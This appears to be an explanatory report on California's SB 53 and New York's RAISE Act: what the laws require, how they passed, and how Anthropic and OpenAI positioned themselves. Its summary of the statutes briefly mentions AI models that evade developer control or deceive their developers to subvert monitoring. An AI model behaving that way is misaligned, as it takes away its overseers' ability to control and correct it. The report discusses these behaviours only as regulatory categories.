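# Where frontier AI companies stood on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

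## What the two laws require and how they were passed

In 2025 California and New York became the first US states to pass laws on the safety of the most powerful AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually called SB 53, after its bill number, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act is called the RAISE Act. The final texts share most of their wording, and both require a handful of companies to publish how they deal with the risk of catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. The companies responded differently. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, endorsed SB 53. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, asked California to let federal or European commitments count as compliance. Google, Meta and other large developers spoke mostly through trade associations. The split might be due to compliance costs, the wish for a single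 federal rule, or differing beliefs about how soon AI will match people at most important work. Weighing these explanations requires knowing what the laws require, which is less than some of the commentary suggests.

### From a vetoed bill to two laws

SB 53 followed a more demanding bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. SB 1047, which reached the governor in 2024, covered models that took 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out the earlier bill's terms. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down entirely, hire outside auditors and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated which models the bill covered.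 If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it treated a model's size as a measure of danger. Smaller, specialised models could turn out "equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, while the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He accepted that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided that it was based on evidence and science.

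To gather that evidence, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on 17 June 2025. The report adopted the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific review. A government that acts early may impose useless rules, but one that waits for proof of harm may be too late to prevent it. The report therefore favoured measures that produce evidence, such as published safety information, access for outside researchers, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

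The California Report on Frontier AI Policy cited oil and tobacco companies, which had misrepresented what they knew while governments were deciding what to do. The report did not attribute the same motives to AI companies, but it concluded that policymakers should draw on the industry's expertise and also have outsiders check its claims, an approach known as "trust but verify". It also argued that the evidence had changed since the veto. By early 2025 OpenAI was reporting medium risk in its own tests for weapons-related knowledge, hacking and autonomy. A few months later Anthropic put extra safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

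The report endorsed no bill, and both sides of the debate on SB 53 quoted it. In its letter of support, Anthropic presented the bill as putting the report's "trust but verify" approach into practice. Three business associations cited a passage that warns against using a company's size to decide whether a law covers it, as SB 53 does in part. Both citations are fair, but the enacted law is much weaker than the report on independent checking. It requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors, but does not require them to use any.

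SB 53 began as a smaller bill, with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Wiener added the transparency duties on 9 July 2025, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Weeks earlier, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a federal budget bill. Amendments over the summer narrowed SB 53, largely to meet objections from business groups. The state Senate gave its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (California Governor's Office, 2025), which announced the signing, described the law as filling a gap left by the federal government.

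New York's legislature had moved first, passing the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, five days before the California report came out, but the bill did not go to Governor Kathy Hochul until December. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her objection that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she proposed replacing the whole text with California's, and the sponsors negotiated some stricter provisions back in. She signed on 19 December with a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill on condition that the legislature then passes agreed changes. The legislature passed the amending bill, S8828, which became law on 27 March 2026 according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session*. Anything written about RAISE before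 that date may therefore describe a text that never took effect.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, classifies developers by computing power and then by revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A frontier developer is one that has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model and face only the lighter rules. A small laboratory that trains one would count as large if its corporate group had enough revenue.

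The duties concern catastrophic risk, which has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
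- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The law does not count lawful federal government activity or information already publicly available in similar form. It does not treat a fall in a company's share price as property damage. It also does not cover biased decisions, deepfakes or lost jobs, which take up much of the wider debate about AI.

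**The framework.** Every large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The statute lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities would become dangerous, the safeguards that follow from them, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The law sets no standard for any of these topics, so a company with lax thresholds complies as long as it publishes and follows them.

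Still, SB 53 requires a large developer to "comply with" its own framework, so breaking the framework is illegal. The leading companies had published such documents voluntarily for some time, but could depart from them without legal consequences. A developer may change its framework, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Awkwardly, the state will probably have more to enforce against a company that makes precise commitments than against one that makes vague ones.

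A developer of any size must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers must list the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a new model, meets the requirement if it contains all this information. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe the type of information removed, explain why they removed it, and keep the full version for five years. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

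A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer names another reasonable schedule, and they stay confidential.

**Incident reports.** All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is again narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so secretly copying them would not by itself trigger a report. Loss of control of a model must also cause death or injury, and a catastrophic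 risk must have materialised and caused harm. However, a model that deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring counts even if nobody is harmed, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Incident reporting is the only part of SB 53 that allows deemed compliance, which means treating a developer as meeting a state law because it meets another set of rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard then satisfies the state's reporting rule, but it breaks California law if it fails to meet that standard. The provision does not cover the framework or the transparency report, and European rules cannot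 qualify.

**Whistleblowers.** SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or the responsible people inside the company. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The final amendments removed contractors, and other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

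SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that never publishes its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

Some accounts of the signed act include provisions from an earlier draft. The United States Studies Centre gives fines of up to $10 million for repeated violations, and some descriptions of the law include a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The Assembly committee lists both among the provisions that the September 2025 amendments removed. California did adopt standards for independent AI audits in 2026, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported, but in separate laws.

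### The final RAISE Act beside SB 53

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the entire June 2025 text. Most of the new text comes from SB 53. The two laws share definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident, as well as the ten topics of the framework and the contents of the transparency report. The table shows the coverage and the provisions that differ most.

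| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, but only for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research at the state's accredited universities is exempt |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if life is at risk | Within 72 hours of establishing an incident, or of having grounds for a reasonable belief in one; 24 hours if life is at risk |
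| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the office's costs |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's comparison of the two statutes, agrees on these points. It adds that the original bill set penalties of $10 million and $30 million, figures that people still cite, as they do the old California ones.

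The two laws also differ in smaller ways. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic in its framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A developer that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries can name a reasonable one in California, but in New York the new office has to agree to it. Both states have the same federal option for incident reports, except that in New York the developer must send the state a copy whenever it reports to the federal government. Only New York requires the disclosure statement, in which a privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. A developer that fails to file the statement faces a fine of $1,000 a day.

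The rule-making power could be the most important addition in the long run. New York's office may write regulations to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year. A company that finds the two laws equally tolerable today therefore has a reason to watch New York more closely.

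The final RAISE Act is somewhat stricter than SB 53 and much milder than the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the act's sponsors stressed everything that goes beyond California's law. Route Fifty, comparing the act with the June bill, called the outcome watered down in its headline.

New York is only now setting up enforcement of the RAISE Act. Its new office, DIGIT, got its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened registration on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).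 Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines alongside those of California and New York.

### What counts as a company's position

The evidence for each company's position varies considerably in quality, and accounts of the fight over these laws often don't distinguish between different kinds of evidence.

A registered position is the firmest evidence of where a company stands, because it is public, comes from the company itself, and applies to a specific bill on a specific date. In California, an organisation can tell the committee hearing a bill that it supports it, opposes it, or is "oppose unless amended", meaning that it would drop its opposition if the bill's author made specified changes. For the hearing on SB 53 on 11 September 2025, the committee's register lists Anthropic in support and no other frontier developer in any category.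 Five business associations opposed the bill outright, and four other organisations were "oppose unless amended". OpenAI, Google and Meta are not listed, but this does not show that they were neutral, since a company can write to the governor or send lobbyists without registering a position. Entries can also be out of date, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update theirs after the previous week's amendments.

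A signed letter is nearly as good as a register entry and usually more informative, because it includes reasons and conditions, while the register has only a single word. In its letter, for instance, Anthropic supports SB 53 but says federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones. A company that asks for changes to a bill does not necessarily oppose it.

Remarks by a spokesperson rank lower as evidence. They are attributable, but they tend to be short and seldom refer to a particular version of a bill. Once a governor has signed, a company also risks nothing by praising the law. Such a remark is decent evidence of how the company wanted to appear that day, but weak evidence of what it had asked for in private.

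Press reports of lobbying are harder to use because they often describe an industry rather than a company. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 "was weakened after tech industry lobbying". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that "tech and AI lobbyists" won changes that brought RAISE closer to California's law, but did not name their clients. The RAISE sponsors accused tech lobbyists and venture capitalists of spending millions against the bill, but they were parties to the fight and named no company either. These reports give good reason to think that the industry pressed for changes, but attributing a specific request to OpenAI or Meta requires a document or a named witness.

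Membership of a trade association that lobbied is the weakest evidence of a company's position. Associations speak for many companies, and outsiders rarely learn which members pushed for a position and which merely put up with it. When Tech:NYC (2025), an association of New York technology companies, welcomed the signed RAISE Act as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy", its statement showed that the association was content with the act but revealed very little about any one member's view. The same caution applies to money from a company's investors and to the private views of its executives, unless the company has adopted them.

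## Anthropic's case for SB 53

Anthropic's position is the best documented of any developer's, with a public endorsement, a letter to the legislature and an entry in the committee's register. Anthropic (2025) announced the endorsement on 8 September 2025, five days before the final Senate vote. According to KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, it was the first large AI company to back the bill. The register lists more than 50 supporters, including unions, children's groups and AI safety organisations, and Anthropic is the only frontier developer among them.

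The last amendments narrowing the bill were dated 5 September, three days before Anthropic publicly endorsed it. Besides the audits and the higher fines, the changes listed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it would have endorsed the version with audits.

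### Why it backed a state law

Anthropic said that it would prefer one federal law to a patchwork of state ones, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued much the same a year earlier in a letter to Newsom about SB 1047, which said that catastrophic risks might be best handled federally but that the company feared Congress would not act in time (Anthropic, 2024). Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported that Anthropic had also opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, calling it "too blunt". The argument for state law depends on Congress being slow and the danger being close. Congress had passed no such law by September 2025. The timing of the danger is a matter of forecasting, and the 2024 letter put serious misuse perhaps one to three years away.

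Anthropic also liked that the bill leaves the choice of safeguards to each developer, and contrasted this with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. In a letter on SB 1047 dated 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) had argued that nobody yet knew which precautions would prevent an AI catastrophe, so the state might well require the wrong ones. It gave the example of its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as its models become more capable. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, but the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. This is a good argument for letting companies choose their own tests, though a weaker one against having an outsider check them.

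Much of what the bill required was already normal practice. Anthropic published its scaling policy and detailed system cards, and it said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had done this while growing fast, so other large companies could do it too.

Anthropic argued that even if companies already followed these practices, a law was needed because they could stop voluntary practices at any time. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law ensured such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition intensifies.

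SB 53 requires a company to follow whatever it puts in the framework it files under the law. Anthropic published a new document for this purpose, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and said that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Anthropic can therefore still drop a promise that appears only in the older policy, although the law forbids the company to mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

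### Competition and the temptation to disclose less

Anthropic argued that without the bill, developers competing to build increasingly powerful models "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes. This is a collective-action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

Suppose companies A and B are about to release competing models. Each can publish its risk assessments or keep them private. Publishing takes staff time, may delay the release and gives customers a list of the model's faults. If only one company publishes, it loses business to the other. If both publish, neither loses business to the other, and both benefit from public trust and each other's findings. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

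| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A stays silent** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

A does better by staying silent whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B publishes, and 2 instead of 1 if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so both stay silent and get 2, although each would get 3 if both published. A mutual promise to publish doesn't help much, because each company gains by breaking it. With a 2-point penalty for silence, A gets only 2 by staying silent if B publishes and 0 if B doesn't, so it does better by publishing in either case.

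The example works only if companies benefit from disclosing less, and Anthropic has sometimes suggested that they don't. In March 2025, responding to a draft of the California working group's report, Anthropic described transparency as potentially cheap and a way to draw companies into "positive-sum competitions". In the endorsement, it said that sharing its safety research strengthened its work. If openness attracts customers or improves the product, companies will publish anyway and the law adds little. The voluntary frameworks that already existed are fairly consistent with this. But Anthropic was predicting what would happen as models became more powerful, and it named no company that had already cut back. The prediction is plausible, though the endorsement offers no evidence for it.

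The penalty also has to be large enough to change a company's decision. In October 2025 Amodei said Anthropic's annualized revenue was $7 billion, so SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million equals about 75 minutes of sales. The fine alone would hardly deter a company that expected to gain much from secrecy, but bad publicity or fines for a series of violations might.

Even with a much larger fine, Company B could still publish a vague framework, and Company A would then be tempted to make its own vaguer.

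### What Anthropic wanted beyond the bill

In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic said developers should have to give more detail about their tests, their evaluations and the measures they take to reduce risk.

Anthropic was also uneasy about using computing power to decide which models the law covers. It called the threshold of 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. The Assembly committee raised the same concern, noting that as training becomes more efficient, a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less computing power. Anthropic did not say what test it would prefer.

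Finally, Anthropic wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changes, a power that New York's RAISE Act later granted in part.

Wiener had just amended the bill to simplify the disclosures, exclude every model below the computing threshold and remove the attorney general's power to adjust the law's coverage. In effect, Anthropic endorsed the narrowed bill while asking for some of what the amendments had taken out. It did not ask to restore the audits or the higher fines. Its letter to the legislature, as the committee printed it, repeats most of the public announcement but replaces the requests with a remark that no major piece of legislation is perfect.

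### What had changed since SB 1047

Anthropic had been much less supportive of SB 1047. In the July 2024 letter, it wrote that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form" and promised its support only if the legislature made all the changes it proposed. The legislature made many of them. On 21 August Amodei told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". He added that Anthropic was not certain of this, and he did not ask Newsom to sign. A year later he told KQED that the company had had "mixed feelings".

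The table follows Anthropic's main requests through both bills. The middle column gives the position in August 2024, as Anthropic described it to Newsom.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies decide what their safety protocols contain | State guidance not binding, but audits mandatory | Companies decide; no audits |
| No new regulator for frontier models | Proposed regulator dropped; some powers moved to an existing agency | No new regulator |
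| Little enforcement before harm occurs | Narrowed, but the attorney general could still seek court orders | Fines for missing documents, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework |
| 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | Deadline still too short for Anthropic | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk |
| Narrower whistleblower rules, without contractors | Still too broad for Anthropic | Employees in certain safety roles only |
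| No duty on cloud providers to check their customers | Duty kept | No such duty |
| Liability after a catastrophe if a poor protocol contributed to it | Included | Not included |

SB 53 dropped or changed almost everything Anthropic had objected to, even the number of days for reporting an incident. Some of these changes were concessions to business groups, so Anthropic's letter was not necessarily the cause.

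The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the endorsement. In July 2024 Anthropic had called liability the core of its proposal. Developers would choose their own precautions, but if a catastrophe occurred and a developer's inadequate protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic expected this to work better than state rules because developers knew most about their own systems.

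In his August letter, Amodei listed three essentials for any law on frontier models: transparency, incentives to make safety plans effective, and as little collateral damage as possible. He warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

SB 53 does somewhat better than that because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but a weak framework is still legal. SB 53 is incomplete by the standard Amodei set in 2024, yet liability was not among the additions Anthropic asked for in September 2025. Anthropic gave no reason in its endorsement. After the veto, it may have judged that a disclosure law was the most that could pass. A law without liability is also cheaper for Anthropic, and nothing it published in September 2025 shows which consideration mattered more.

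However, Anthropic had come to support broader powers for regulators. In July 2024, it wanted to let a state agency change the coverage threshold only by raising it, so that the law would apply to fewer models over time. By September 2025, it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, with no such restriction.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The most serious objection to Anthropic's position uses the company's own arguments. If Anthropic already does most of what SB 53 requires, complying costs it little, while a rival that does less has to hire staff, run tests and publish the results. Anthropic could therefore gain from the law even if the public did not. On this view, the "level playing field" it asked for would mean making rivals do what Anthropic mostly does already.

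David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made a broader version of the charge on 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed the bill. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, about why people should take the dangers of AI seriously. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused AI safety groups of using their influence in California to make law for the whole country (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic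 in clash with Trump administration*).

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing". In a reply to Sacks quoted by Gizmodo, Clark said working with start-ups had changed the company's views on regulation and on the importance of a federal standard. Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

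Amodei is more convincing on start-ups, at least for this law. The exemption isn't complete, but it spares small developers the framework requirement and the law's fines. Sacks's claim about responsibility is also weak for SB 53. Wiener wrote the bill, three advocacy groups sponsored it, and Anthropic endorsed it in the last week of the session.

The exemption does not answer the objection about large rivals. To answer it, Anthropic has to rely on its claim that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft were already doing similar things. If they were, the law gave Anthropic little advantage over them, but it also changed little at first. The case for the law then depends on the prediction that, without it, competition would later have made these companies disclose less. If that prediction is wrong, SB 53 is mostly harmless paperwork for companies like these. The objection is strongest for a large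 developer that had published little, because the law would still be a burden for it.

Some investors worried more about where such laws might lead. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups. But he objected that it regulates how companies develop the technology, which he said risks "entrenching the biggest players" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). SB 53 does not tell developers how to train a model, so his criticism applies better to a stricter future law than to SB 53 itself.

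The motives of the people involved don't settle much. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that has invested in it. Axios asked whether Sacks, who came to the White House from Silicon Valley finance, was in any position to complain of regulatory capture. Anthropic can benefit from a law and also sincerely think it necessary. In its 2024 letters, Anthropic argued for compulsory disclosure more than a year before Sacks's attack. This is some evidence that it didn't invent the concern for the occasion, though a company can hold a self-serving view for a long time.

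The quarrel resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Amodei, answering criticism from the investor Gavin Baker, wrote on X that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks then compared an AI regulator to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues driving licences, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval. SB 53 does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so it creates no such queue. Kahn largely took Amodei's side on regulation, but he accepted that big companies probably find it easier to comply with rules.

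Critics of Anthropic's closeness to policymakers can also point to the later career of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the leaders of Newsom's working group. On 21 January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects members of Anthropic's board and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. He then left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work. The company named him to the post on 4 August 2026, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026). The working group had published its final report seven months before the first appointment and more than a year before the second, and the dates alone are not evidence that Anthropic influenced the report.

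## OpenAI's case for counting federal and European commitments as compliance

Like Anthropic, OpenAI said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. Anthropic concluded that California should legislate while Congress delayed, but OpenAI wanted California to accept commitments developers had already made elsewhere. In a letter to Governor Newsom dated 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the state to consider developers "compliant with its state requirements when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" or enter into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025).

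The framework Lehane named was the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The agency was the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. Either commitment would have been enough to count as compliance.

OpenAI already qualified because it had announced the week before that it would sign the Code, and it had committed to letting CAISI evaluate its models for capabilities relevant to national security. Most of its rivals also qualified. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported in September 2025 that most frontier developers apart from Meta had signed the Code. The proposal would therefore have exempted nearly every company that SB 53 was written for, and Meta could have qualified by reaching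 an agreement with CAISI.

The letter never mentions SB 53, but the bill was then before the State Assembly and was the obvious target. One of the letter's milder sentences recommends that California integrate the Code and CAISI agreements into "any compliance pathway", which could mean only accepting documents written for Brussels as California filings. The formal request, which Lehane set in bold, goes much further. It would count a company as compliant for signing a commitment, even if the company didn't keep it, and it makes no exception for incident reports or whistleblowers.

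OpenAI (2025) published a summary the next day that made the same request. The letter had introduced the European code first, but the summary began with federal agreements and described the choice as one between national standards and a patchwork of rules from about 1,000 state bills.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

The letter's main argument was that California's rules would duplicate existing ones. Lehane wrote that the European code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". This is largely true, since both require a safety framework and documentation for each model. But SB 53 lets a developer reuse its paperwork. A system card can serve as the transparency report, and the same framework can serve both jurisdictions if it covers California's ten topics. OpenAI would still have had to deal with the differences between the rules and with a second government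 that could take enforcement action.

Lehane also argued that national bodies can do safety testing "that a state simply cannot do", because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. He was right that some tests need that expertise, but SB 53 leaves testing to developers, not California. That August the bill still included audits, but independent auditors would have done them.

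The capacity argument works better as a case for incentives. CAISI can't force developers to submit models, so a state that rewards cooperation might get more models tested by experts. Whether the reward is worthwhile depends on how many developers would not cooperate otherwise, and OpenAI had agreed to cooperate without one.

In its letter, OpenAI asked California to exempt small developers from rules that larger companies can bear more easily. It made the point more bluntly in a public post: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." This is a good reason for a revenue threshold, which SB 53 already had and which legislators raised a few weeks later. But it does little to support OpenAI's proposal, which would have let a large company avoid the law's requirements by signing a federal or European commitment.

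Lehane warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation". The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) of 1970 requires environmental reviews of projects, and OpenAI's post blamed it for making housing much harder to build. The comparison is poor because SB 53 requires no approval before a release, and only the attorney general can sue for its penalties.

Lehane's last reason was competition with China. He wrote that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would gain if inconsistent rules slowed their American competitors. He compared the situation to the Space Race and asked how California's aerospace industry would have fared under rules that impeded innovation. The argument holds only if SB 53 added enough work, beyond what Europe already required, to slow an American developer noticeably, and Lehane did not estimate that work. SB 53 does not exempt foreign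 developers, although California would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no presence in the United States.

### What a signature would have replaced

The proposal treated the Code and a CAISI agreement as interchangeable with each other and with state law. They differ a great deal.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | CAISI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publication** | Framework and transparency reports, with redactions explained | Framework and model documentation required, but not full publication | None required |
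| **Incident reports** | To the state within 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | To EU authorities, with deadlines that depend on severity | None required |
| **Whistleblowers** | Ban on retaliation, with a right to sue; anonymous internal channel | Some protections | None |
| **Penalties** | Up to $1 million per violation | None in the Code; fines under the AI Act | None |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the Code and SB 53 both set tiered deadlines for reporting incidents, and that most of the frameworks it examined protect whistleblowers.

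Europe's law is stricter than California's in some respects. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It also lets regulators fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

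A CAISI agreement is much weaker than either. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a Substack critique by nomadsvagabonds, points out that such agreements are voluntary arrangements for particular tests. The results need not be public, and California can't enforce the agreements. CAISI tests models but doesn't regulate them, so a developer that disliked its findings could release the model anyway. The proposal treated this agreement as equal to the Code, which would have let a developer qualify for an exemption through the weaker of the two.

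### What the public would have lost

SB 53 lets California's attorney general sue a developer that releases a new model without publishing a summary of its risk assessments, or that breaks its own framework. Under OpenAI's proposal, the state could not have sued a developer with a CAISI agreement, even if the developer had published nothing.

OpenAI was already publishing system cards and a safety framework voluntarily, so it probably would not have stopped immediately. But the public would have lost the guarantee that OpenAI would keep publishing these documents and honor the commitments in them.

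A dispute in February 2026 shows why the guarantee matters. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy and that, based on tests and the judgement of OpenAI's internal experts, this model had not shown that capability. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, rejected OpenAI's interpretation and accused the company of failing to admit that it hadn't followed its plan.

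The accusation raises a legal question under SB 53 that the attorney general can investigate, though it is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law. If California had adopted the August proposal, the state would have considered OpenAI compliant because of its signature, regardless of what was in the framework.

The loss from deemed compliance would have been smaller for incident reports, and it would have fallen more on state officials than on the public. CalMatters (2025) noted that the public can't obtain these reports through records requests, although the state may share them with the legislature and the governor, with trade secrets removed. Only an anonymised annual summary is due, starting in 2027.

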